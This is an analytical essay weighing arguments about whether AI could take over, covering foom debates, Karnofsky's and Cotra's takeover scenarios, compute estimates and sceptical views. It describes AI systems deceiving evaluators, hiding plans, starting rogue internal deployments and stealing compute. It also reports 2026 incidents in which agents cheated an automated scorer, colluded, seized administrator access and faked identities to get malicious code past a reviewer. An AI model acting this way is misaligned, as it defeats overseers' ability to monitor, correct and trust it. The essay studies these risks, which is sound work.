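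Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools, including better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. The team had a better start than almost any basement project could have. Yet it never became extraordinarily productive, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that tools depend on "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community", not just a few key ones.

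In 2011 he compared a mind to New York. The city has many design faults, and a planner could easily draw a better one, but if somebody built it in the desert, hardly anyone would move there. People go to New York because so many others are already there doing so many different things.

Hanson also argued that an AI able to take over a world of roughly ten billion people would need about ten billion times the capacity of one person, and that it would presumably start with less than one person's. In the farming and industrial revolutions, the places that went first gained only a modest lead because others copied or traded with them.

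Yudkowsky answered by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Their ancestors split from ours only about five million years ago, and their brains have almost exactly the same areas as ours, though some are smaller. Yet chimpanzees do no science. A fairly small change in design seems to have made an enormous difference. He guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as important as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. The AI wouldn't have to gather its knowledge slowly, since it could read the internet. If it thought a million times faster than a person, it would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

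Hanson accepted that humans had gained something important, probably the ability to pass on culture through language. But that was one change, and people then needed a very long time to accumulate everything they passed on. He doubted that there were several more changes of that size for one team to find, and he noted that other people would have fast computers too. He still thought that Yudkowsky had a small chance of being right and that somebody should work on the problem.

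Yudkowsky and Hanson have both been partly right about AI so far. Yudkowsky's point about reading the internet looks much better than it did in 2011, because a few months of training now let an LLM absorb a large part of what people have written. He also doubted that AI would consist of many narrow specialists, each as good as a person at one job, and single LLMs now do a wide range of work. But the history of LLMs fits Hanson's view of the size of the project. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, commented on *Foom & Doom 1* that a 30-page guide could explain much of how a modern LLM works, but that getting there still took many years of research. Distillation also passes abilities from one model to another far more cheaply than Yudkowsky expected.

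None of this refutes Byrnes, whose claim is about a method that nobody has built, but it leaves him with little direct support. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Foom and Doom 1* accepted that AI is nowhere near the limits of efficiency, but complained that only Byrnes's intuition supported the claim that a small, little-known group would get there suddenly. The complaint seems fair, because evidence that a much cheaper method is possible isn't evidence about who will find it or how many others will be close behind.

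### Whether a new method would join existing models

Greenblatt objects that somebody will have a worse version of the new method before anyone has the complete one, and that people will combine this early version with LLMs because doing so gives useful results sooner. Big companies will also run it on big clusters of chips long before it is efficient enough for a gaming GPU. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on such a GPU, somebody with a much larger cluster will have automated big parts of AI research. By the time the small team succeeded, a large company would already have very powerful AI.

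Byrnes doubts that the two methods would combine well. An LLM learns to produce what people would write in a given situation. A person who hears something puzzling asks what it means instead of just repeating it, and Byrnes thinks a habit of imitation would get in the way of this kind of learning. He compares the new method to AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go without studying human games and went on to beat programs that had. Greenblatt replied that this comparison supports his own view, since the earlier Go programs were already quite good. By analogy, he argued, LLMs would do a substantial share of human work before the new method overtook them.

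Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about how quickly an AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Byrnes says that AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little to go far beyond it. Greenblatt estimates that going far beyond that level took 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expects slower gains near the level of top experts, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute. He puts the distance from a skilled person to a strongly superhuman AI at 5.5 standard deviations. If the rate near top experts held over that whole distance, the AI would need about 40,000 times as much compute. A team with ten chips would then need 400,000, unless it found a more efficient method first.

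Another commenter made a related argument from biology. Evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that help on their own. Researchers who discovered a few of the parts would get a modest AI, and other people would have time to notice. Somebody else objected that engineers who copy a steam engine piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until they add the last piece. Byrnes similarly thought that a partial copy of the brain might work but would do nothing that LLMs couldn't already do, so nobody would pay attention until it was nearly complete. This is his best reply to the claim that there would be a long warning, because people judge a new method by what existing products can do. But as LLMs improve, the new method also has to be better before it threatens a world that uses them.

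In their 2025 story, Yudkowsky and Soares no longer put their AI in a basement. A large company called Galvanic develops the AI, Sable, though this doesn't mean they have ruled out a small project. The story keeps Bostrom's covert phase but doesn't need a secret laboratory. Galvanic's managers, engineers and customers all know that Sable exists, and they pay for its chips while it hides its plans.

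## The view that developers and governments would supply the resources

In the Sable story, Galvanic pays for everything until the escape. Some researchers think real companies would keep paying right up to the takeover. The company that trains a powerful AI has already bought the chips to run it, connect it to the internet and put it to work, so the AI doesn't need to acquire a budget.

Some history supports this view. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Scott Alexander recalls that people used to dismiss worries about AI because somebody would first have to get billions of dollars of compute "magically". Companies then got those billions by ordinary means.

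### An AI that its owner sets to work

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, made the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He leaves aside why AI systems would turn on people and asks whether they would win if they did. Bostrom had imagined an AI far cleverer than any human, but Karnofsky assumes only that each AI can do whatever a person can do from a computer at home, and he thinks such AIs could win by numbers alone.

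Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so a company that has just finished training one owns enough chips to run an enormous number of copies. Karnofsky expects the company to run them because they would make money, for instance by inventing things or trading shares. Later, other companies and governments would let AI systems make business decisions and operate robots, cars and military drones. The AIs would mostly behave well during this period, just as people planning a revolution mostly avoid attacking the government when they have no chance of winning. This good behaviour would persuade people to make more AIs.

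Eventually the AIs would need somewhere to work that people couldn't shut down, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies might rent servers in their own names, or the AIs might fake their records so that a company believed its data centre was earning money. The AIs might also make a deal with a government. So even on this view they would have to obtain some resources for themselves, but by then they would have a huge workforce and many people who do business with them.

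He also considers what would happen if people were more cautious and ran only a few AIs. There would then be many chips that an escaped AI could rent or hack, and few other AIs competing for them. This argument is a little suspect because it concludes that caution and recklessness both lead to danger. In the cautious case, the AI would also have to find its own compute rather than having it supplied.

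Later in 2022, Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra told a more detailed story in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, about a company called Magma and its model, Alex. Magma trains Alex to do scientific research on a computer, and people give it high scores for work they like. Because people make mistakes, Alex sometimes scores higher by deceiving them. It learns to look honest and to cheat only when it is unlikely to be caught.

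Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on chips, robots and better AI, all connected to the internet. Cotra adds in a note that Magma might also let Alex invest money, hire people and operate machinery remotely. Alex doesn't have to divert any of these resources, because the work Magma assigns already makes it more powerful. Better chip designs allow more copies to run, and profits buy more chips. Magma's researchers are soon like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries. They can tell whether profits are rising but no longer understand the individual decisions. At some point the copies can better achieve their goals by seizing the data centre than by obeying.

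Cotra says events are very unlikely to follow this exact course. She claims takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training keeps working as models grow, and companies take only basic precautions against takeover. She uses the first and third as a starting point for discussion and doesn't claim they are true. A reader who expects companies to be more careful than Magma can therefore accept her argument and still think a takeover unlikely.

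### How many copies the chips could run

Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. The training compute would therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Equivalently, the chips that trained the model could run some 300 million copies for a year, which he compares to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. But he was imagining a training run in about 2036, 2,000 times the size of the largest runs of 2025. A run the size of those in 2025, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be enough for only about 160,000 copies for a year.

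We can also estimate how many copies of an AI a company could run from the number of chips it has. Suppose it has 200,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 30 per cent of that capacity. Together the chips do 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, they can run 600,000 copies.

These inputs are illustrative. The number of chips is Galvanic's, and the 30 per cent allows for time the chips spend waiting for data. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ is a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain. Using Carlsmith's estimate instead reduces the total to 60,000.

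Memory lowers the result further. The chips have to hold the model's weights, plus working memory for what each copy has read and written during its current task. Suppose the model has a trillion one-byte weights and each chip holds 80 gigabytes. A group of 16 chips then holds 1,280 gigabytes, and the weights fill 1,000 of those. The copies in a group can share one set of weights, but their working memory has to fit in the remaining 280 gigabytes. The 200,000 chips make 12,500 groups, each with enough processing power for 48 copies.

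| Working memory per copy | Copies per group of 16 chips | Copies in total | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 gigabytes | 48 | 600,000 | Arithmetic |
| 10 gigabytes | 28 | 350,000 | Memory |
| 40 gigabytes | 7 | 87,500 | Memory |

An agent on a long and complicated task needs more working memory than a chatbot answering a short question, so the bottom row may be more relevant to a takeover than the top row. Newer chips have more memory, which helps meet this need.

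Cotra estimates that a much bigger model, storing as much information as a human brain, would need about 1,000 of the best chips of early 2021, so 200,000 chips could hold only 200 copies of its weights. But each group of 1,000 chips would have enough computing power to use every weight about 100 times as often as a brain uses each of its connections. The company would therefore have a few hundred very fast copies of the model instead of a large number of copies.

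Even the full 600,000 copies are few compared with eight billion people. Working day and night, they would put in as many hours as about 2.5 million people with 40-hour jobs. That is far more staff than any AI company has, and they could plausibly transform its research. But for AIs to outnumber humanity, Karnofsky needs their population to grow enormously after the first copies start work, which depends on how quickly they can earn money, make the software more efficient and get more chips.

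### Cotra's judgement in the summer of 2026

Cotra, who was working at METR by 2026, was one of three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. She wrote afterwards that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026).

Cotra was describing a distance, not a probability of more than 50 per cent. Her starting point was the kind of cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, such as a single agent editing the tests it had to pass. The incident went far beyond that in the number of agents and in their cooperation, ambition and deception. She thought that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a secret rogue deployment going inside their own company, and that they would probably be capable of setting one up within six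 months. She didn't predict a takeover in that time. We also can't infer much from the first half of the distance about the second, which includes getting power over governments and armies.

In her judgement, the route to takeover runs through the AI company itself. She says in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that compute is much easier to get inside the company than outside. An agent with an ordinary employee's credentials might be able to start more agents. She imagines a foothold of 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 of them. In a data centre with 600,000 copies, even 10,000 would be less than 2 per cent of the total.

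The rogue agents could then recruit each new model as the company finished it, or tamper with its training data. Staff would be handing more and more of their work to AI, so a few odd results might not attract attention. Governments and armed forces would come to depend on the same models. Patel forecasts that most of the world's compute will belong to OpenAI and Anthropic from 2028. If so, a rogue deployment at either company could reach a large share of it.

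This differs from the story of Alex, in which Magma knowingly gave the AI everything it used. The agents Cotra describes in 2026 would take a small share of the company's chips without permission, so they would have to stay hidden for a while. This would be much easier than hiding a secret laboratory, because people would expect the company's data centre to be full of AI agents.

### Handing over decisions step by step

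People could also give up power without any deception. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers. If AI can replace all of them, the people in charge have less reason to care what everyone else wants.

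Each decision to replace people with AI could be sensible for whoever makes it. A company that insists on human managers may lose to a competitor that doesn't, and a country that keeps AI out of its army may fear one that uses it. The effects also spread, since businesses that profit from AI can use their money to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could permanently lose their influence in this way even if no AI tried to seize power. This is a more detailed version of what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, and it wouldn't require the AI to have any resources of its own.

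An essay on Astral Codex Ten, based partly on conversations with Daniel Kokotajlo while he worked at OpenAI, argues that people might fail to stop an AI takeover even if they saw it coming. It draws a comparison with the history of Native Americans and European settlers. A leader who was losing a war might offer the British a foothold in exchange for military help, and his enemies would then need the French. Everyone could see where this was going, but they couldn't coordinate well enough to prevent it. Similarly, the United States might use AI in a few important places to get ahead of China, and China might do the same, with both putting off the question of whether they can trust the AI.

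The history shows that people invite dangerous allies when they are frightened of somebody else. It is less convincing about what happens after that, because European settlers brought their own weapons and could get more from kingdoms across the ocean, whereas AI systems would at first depend on their hosts for every chip. Gradual disempowerment would also probably take years, and people could still vote for much of that time, though it is unclear whether they would use their votes to prevent it before doing without AI became too expensive.

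### A leader who wants power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster way to seize a country. Anyone attempting a coup has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and the coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this protection.

Davidson and colleagues worry about three things. A head of state or chief executive could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone who helps build a model could give it a secret loyalty, which would remain when the government or army began to use it. A small group could also have exclusive access to the most capable AI, which would give it far better help with planning, hacking or designing weapons than anyone who might resist.

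A successful coup of this kind would be human misuse of AI, but it is relevant to an AI takeover because the new ruler would provide nearly everything an AI needs. A president can pay for data centres out of taxes, order the army to install the system and have people arrested for interfering with it. The AI wouldn't have to persuade the public. If it later stopped obeying the ruler, the money, weapons and legal authority it needed would already be in place.

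Davidson and colleagues give good reasons to fear the coup, but an AI takeover also requires the leader to lose control afterwards, which is far from guaranteed. A dictator whose life depends on an AI's loyalty has a strong reason to check it, and might use several systems to monitor one another. But dictators are often badly informed, and this one would have spent the previous months removing the officials most likely to bring bad news.

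### Whether people could take the resources back

A company that lets an AI use its chips can also monitor them and switch them off. On 19 July 2026, agents that had obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters were so conspicuous that the company's security staff shut them down very quickly, Cotra told Patel. The agents she studied also had fixed budgets and, during the period her team examined, apparently couldn't start new agents at will. OpenAI later withdrew the main model involved so completely that outside researchers couldn't run further tests on it.

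This is more than Magma does in Cotra's story, where the company notices something alarming, gives Alex a large negative reward and carries on. Cotra expected that shutting a model down would often not seem worth it, because a competitor might release a similar or more dangerous one. OpenAI gave up one model, but it then announced changes meant to make its future models safer, so it clearly intended to build more. In that respect her expectation was about right.

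Her main reply is that people have to agree something is wrong before they will give up a profitable system. When a company finds bad behaviour and trains it away, optimists conclude that the methods work, while pessimists suspect that the model has learned what the tests check, and this disagreement could last for years. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack already had a small version of this problem. They relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read many of the records, and according to Platformer, they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

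Karnofsky adds that using force against the AIs might stop being realistic. Attacking an AI headquarters with human allies and some destructive weapons could be as unattractive as attacking many small countries. It might remain unclear how much of a threat the headquarters posed, and the AIs could spread themselves over several sites.

These replies get stronger as people depend more on AI. They are rather weak early on, when a company can shut down a cluster and lose only some research. So the AI has to behave well enough to be kept running until shutting it down would be a disaster.

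### Whether the copies would report one another

A plan could fail if one of 600,000 copies told the staff about it, which is how human conspiracies often fail. Karnofsky avoids this problem by assuming that the AIs coordinate against people. He uses the same assumption to answer the objection that the AIs of rival companies and countries would keep one another in check. If they cooperate, he argues, only the total numbers of AIs and people matter. That is true, but it leaves open whether they would cooperate.

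In the evidence from July 2026, the METR report identified three to six cases, among the roughly 1,200 agents, in which an agent briefly considered alerting people to hacking, cheating or other bad behaviour, according to Platformer. No agent did so. Patel thinks this is partly because the agents were copies of the same model with nearly the same instructions, so if one was willing to join in, the others probably were too. He also suspects that training had rewarded them for cooperating.

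Cotra told Patel that companies can choose whether to train AIs to cooperate, and that developers have long trained game-playing AIs against each other. Her 2022 essay mentions proposals to reward copies for exposing one another's lies, though she thought these would need a lot of care. Patel also sees a case for having many independently trained models, since a model outside a conspiracy might be more willing to report it. Cotra is doubtful about using open-weight models for this, because she expects the leading companies' systems to be much more capable.

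The essay on Astral Codex Ten suggests rewarding any misaligned AI that confesses. A government or company would promise it a share of whatever it wanted, perhaps its own data centre with free electricity. Researchers could then find out where its training had gone wrong and withdraw the other copies. The offer would appeal only to an AI that didn't expect to win by itself. Even then, the AI would keep quiet if it expected people to break the promise. Kokotajlo worried most that they would, since an AI has no legal right to enforce a contract and the public might hate the idea of housing it.

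He also expected each company's copies to share similar values and act as a bloc. With three to ten such blocs, one might side with people against the others. But the blocs might equally bargain with each other, and people would have little to offer once the AIs controlled most of the economy.

### Commercial reasons to stop bad behaviour

Companies lose money when their products deceive users, break things or get them sued, and they do respond. Platformer describes a study in which the evaluation lab Transluce tested chatbots on 690,853 simulated users in distress. GPT-4o encouraged users' delusions in 82 per cent of chats, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 6 per cent. Platformer attributes the drop to pressure from lawsuits and public concern. This is plausible, but the study doesn't separate the effect of that pressure from other improvements.

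Cotra would have expected this result. She argues that ordinary safety work is good at removing behaviour that people can see and test for, which is also what customers complain about. A model that intended to take over would be pleasant to customers in the meantime. If Magma caught it acting too early and punished it, it might learn to wait for a better opportunity. Commercial pressure would then make the product better without making a takeover any less likely.

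This makes good behaviour in normal use almost useless as evidence against the theory. The agents of July 2026 did behave badly, but they don't look much like Alex. They made little effort to hide from people and acted conspicuously when they had most to lose. Cotra told Patel that they could probably have been much less conspicuous, and that they had concentrated on fooling an automated scorer because they thought it would check their work. She may be right, but the best way to find out would be to run the same model again and tell it that people would read the logs.

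## The view that costs and institutions make a takeover unlikely

Many sceptics think real organisations would be far slower and more careful about handing power to an AI than Magma, the company in Cotra's story. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They call AI "normal" because they expect people to decide, slowly, how much power it gets. They still expect AI to keep improving, and they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant, since they count electricity as a normal technology too.

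*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) sums up the idea: "There is a long causal chain between AI capability increases and societal impact." Companies, regulators and users can intervene along the chain. An AI that improved its own design would still face most of these obstacles, because they lie outside the AI.

### Why organisations might be slow to hand over power

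Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a new AI method from the later work of building products, persuading people to use them and reorganising firms and laws around them. Fast progress in inventing methods doesn't necessarily speed up the later work. Factories could buy electric power for nearly 40 years before it made them much more productive, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines.

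Organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis that had done well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Self-driving cars improved through practice and correction, much like the game-playing program AlphaZero, but took more than two decades instead of a few hours because developers couldn't let them crash as often as AlphaZero lost games.

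Many people can also adopt AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day, according to the 2025 guide. These figures are old and cover people talking to chatbots rather than companies running agents.

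Narayanan and Kapoor think this caution would catch a misaligned AI early, because an AI has to do well in small jobs before anyone trusts it with large ones. Suppose a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible steals them. Its owner would switch it off and redesign it, so it would never get to run a factory.

But Alex would pass those tests, because it behaves well whenever it expects people to check. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it as well as commit it. Much of the disagreement is about whether they are right. A slow handover gives people many chances to notice a problem, but it also gives a well-behaved AI years to earn their trust.

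Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as evidence that competition need not make companies hurry. Waymo, the careful company, now leads, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm, while a crash is obvious. An AI secretly preparing a takeover would be more like social media, since no accident would be visible until late.

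In *AI going rogue*, a review of the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) also want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcome to how people actually build AI into society. For a takeover, the places that matter are AI companies and armies. AI companies are likely to adopt their own models before anyone else does. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is reasonable in an essay about the economy but excludes some of the places where a takeover would be easiest.

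Slow adoption also does nothing to stop theft. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that human criminals don't have to wait for organisations to change their habits. The same is true of an AI that breaks into computers. Their argument about slow adoption is therefore a good answer to Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI systems work in every company and army, but a poor answer to the Sable scenario, in which the AI steals what it needs.

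### How much power intelligence can buy

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people who lived before farming, but their knowledge and tools give them the power to alter the planet's climate. AI is another such tool. On this view, the right comparison is between an AI and people who use AI.

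Narayanan and Kapoor describe the usual fear as a chain in which AI becomes more capable, capability brings power, and power leads to loss of control. They would focus on keeping a very capable AI from getting power. Yudkowsky and others doubt that anyone can do this, so they focus on what the AI's goals would be.

They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think few real tasks are like chess, where a program wins because it can examine far more positions than a person can. An election depends partly on chance, so even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong, and they believe good human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy.

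Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people have reached the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that they always meant people with training and tools, and that a human team could also use any better forecasting program somebody invents.

The prediction about persuasion is hard to test. One study asked people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that people often give to charity willingly. By that standard, an AI could win every debate and raise far more money than human fundraisers without disproving the prediction. Their objection is reasonable, but an experiment that could disprove the prediction might be unethical. An AI might not need to be that persuasive, because it could pay people for work that seemed harmless, and it would need only a few of the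 millions of people it could contact.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had made a related argument in 2022, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. In their view, extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches, because the plan's success depends more on things nobody can predict. People using AI for short tasks, such as writing a program, could therefore compete with an AI that had long-term plans of its own.

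Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every day. A planner who makes the starting measurements 1,000 times as accurate can then forecast only about ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement adds about another ten days.

This argument is strong against a plan that has to foresee everything, but weaker against an AI that watches what happens and changes its plan every hour. Barak and Edelman's answer also requires that people can trust the AI tools they use for the short tasks, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't be sure they could trust theirs.

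### The time and money that physical things take

Turning a design into a physical product is also slow and expensive. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. A chip factory costs billions of dollars. Adding researchers may not speed up research much, either. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years, with no obvious matching increase in the rate of discovery. An AI that planned to take over using a new weapon might need laboratories, materials and years of failed tests, which people would probably notice.

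If an AI had money, a government could freeze its bank account. If the AI somehow controlled its own territory, other countries could blockade it. Even with an army and a large country, Vladimir Putin can't make his neighbours do what he wants.

These objections work best against the most dramatic scenarios. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, quotes one from Yudkowsky in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that returns proteins, and persuades somebody to mix them. The mixture builds microscopic machines, which spread through the air, enter people's blood and kill everyone at once. The essay attributes much public disbelief to stories like this.

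The Nintil essay then considers a scenario without the science-fiction elements. The AI has no advanced nanotechnology or runaway self-improvement, and it can manipulate people no better than the best human con artist. It still thinks fast, remembers everything and plans well, and the essay assumes that somebody has given it a harmful goal. The essay concludes that plenty of risk remains, and that every critique that rejects the risk completely is flawed. It therefore supports scepticism about the means of a takeover, but not about the danger.

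Its most useful point for a sceptic is that an AI's surroundings matter as much as the AI itself. An AI running in a small data centre in the Amazon jungle, or in seventeenth-century London, could do very little. Today it could rent computers from companies that hardly know their customers, and deal with people who are used to meeting on screens. People can change some of these conditions, so the odds in a conflict with an AI aren't fixed.

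The physical objections are also much weaker if people are willing to help the AI, as they are in *AI 2027*. With that much support, it wouldn't have to hide a laboratory and could wait out the years of testing.

### Defences that also use AI

AI that helps attackers can also help defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until it fails. Anyone can download these programs, which for years have found faults on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers became mainly a tool for defenders, who know their own systems better than outsiders do and can repair a fault as soon as they find it.

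Engineers can also use older, simpler protections. They can give a program only the access it needs for its task, make its actions reversible, and build in circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Stock exchanges adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor think such measures would work against both misaligned AIs and human criminals, since both must get through the same defences.

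Kapoor and Narayanan expect some disruption. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they think AI could again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, with schools, hospitals and power grids at particular risk. They say keeping the best models secret would gain only a few months, because open-weight models are that close behind. They would instead put the effort into finding and fixing weaknesses.

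Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism depends on institutions being slow to trust AI with power but quick to use it for protection, and these two assumptions are in tension. If hospitals take decades to adopt new technology, they will presumably be slow to adopt AI defences too, while an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that better defence needs money and planning, and that the American government has been bad at providing either.

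### The argument from many steps

A sceptic can consider a takeover unlikely without being certain that any one of these obstacles would prevent it. If each of the five steps to a takeover independently has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all five succeed is about 3 per cent. Joe Carlsmith made a more careful version of this calculation in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true, and got about 5 per cent by 2070. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

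The weakness of the simple version is that the five steps aren't independent, since a more capable AI would do better at several of them. As an illustration, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI is very capable, in which case it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each step. Otherwise, its chance at each step is 33 per cent.

Each step still has an average chance of about 50 per cent (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.33). But a very capable AI completes all five steps 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), and a less capable one 0.4 per cent of the time (0.33⁵). The overall chance of completing all five is therefore 0.3 × 0.59 + 0.7 × 0.004, or about 18 per cent, six times the sceptic's figure.

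| Steps completed | If the steps are independent | If they all depend on capability | Chance of the latest step, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 32% | 64% |
| 3 | 13% | 24% | 76% |
| 4 | 6% | 21% | 84% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% | 88% |

The last column, which covers the case where the steps depend on capability, explains the difference. Each success is evidence that the AI is one of the very capable ones, so the next success becomes more likely. Someone who gives each step 50 per cent overlooks this.

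The 18 per cent is also an average of two very different situations and describes neither. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean when they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. Early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or going to miss, and better measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero, but it could also show that the risk is high.

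Another reply is that several routes may lead to a takeover. An AI that can't rent computers might steal them, or persuade its owner to buy more. In the five-coin example, the first two steps (a capable system exists, and it has aims that people reject) might be shared by every route, with a 25 per cent chance that both happen. Each route would then need three more heads, a 12.5 per cent chance. With three independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 33 per cent, so the total rises from 3 to 8 per cent. With ten routes the total is 18 per cent, and it can never exceed 25 per cent because every route depends on the first two steps. The routes would also tend to fail together, which would make the increase smaller, for instance if every one of them required the AI to stay hidden from the same security team.

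Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can easily make almost anything look improbable. Before July 2026, somebody could have said that an event like the Hugging Face attack required four steps: isolated agents had to find a way to communicate, none of them could alert the staff, and the group had to reach the internet and then break into another company. If each step had a probability of one half, multiplying them would give about 6 per cent. Events with a 6 per cent chance do happen, but the better explanation is that agents capable of one step were likely to be capable of the others.

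The same objection applies to arguments on the other side. If an author assumes that the AI is extremely capable, that assumption largely determines the conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the problem by giving no probabilities, but this makes it harder to tell how unlikely they think a takeover is.

### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute described a discussion of the danger that it organised among 22 people, some sceptical and some worried. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, and the worried group were all specialists. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics.

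The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the leading questions was whether evaluators such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer to even one of the best questions would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

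The two groups were much closer about the long run. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years was 30 per cent, and the worried group's was 40 per cent. Severe harm included a collapse in population or well-being as well as extinction. So a large part of the disagreement was about speed, as it is between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. The study is dated, since it ended long before agents attacked anyone, but it is still a reason not to expect one bad summer to settle the argument.

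### How sceptics responded to the incidents of 2026

Some commentators objected to the language used about the agents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and hides important issues. In Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth criticises Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as if they were people. "Agents do what their code tells them to do," he says, just as water runs down a slope. The economist Christian Catalini attributes the agents' behaviour to their training and sees no evil intent.

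They are right that words like "brotherhood" can mislead readers about what an AI is. But whether "rogue" is the right word has little bearing on what these agents can do, because software can cause damage without having intentions. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, compares the incidents with the Morris worm, a small program that a student released in 1988. It copied itself to about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, and nobody thought it had a mind. Techdirt doesn't treat the incidents as harmless either, and it describes an agent that invented several human identities to get malicious code past a real reviewer.

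Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives a more substantial explanation of the OpenAI agents' behavior. It says that training had rewarded cheating that nobody detected, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a badly secured test environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. It also says that every prominent incident involved models in training or testing, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards.

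This probably explains a lot of what happened, and it suggests that better security would help. But it does little to answer Cotra, whose takeover scenario starts inside an AI company. The article also calls misalignment an incoherent idea, because people use the word both when a model obeys a harmful instruction and when it disobeys a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid most of this difficulty by keeping to the usual definition, which depends on what the developer or user intended.

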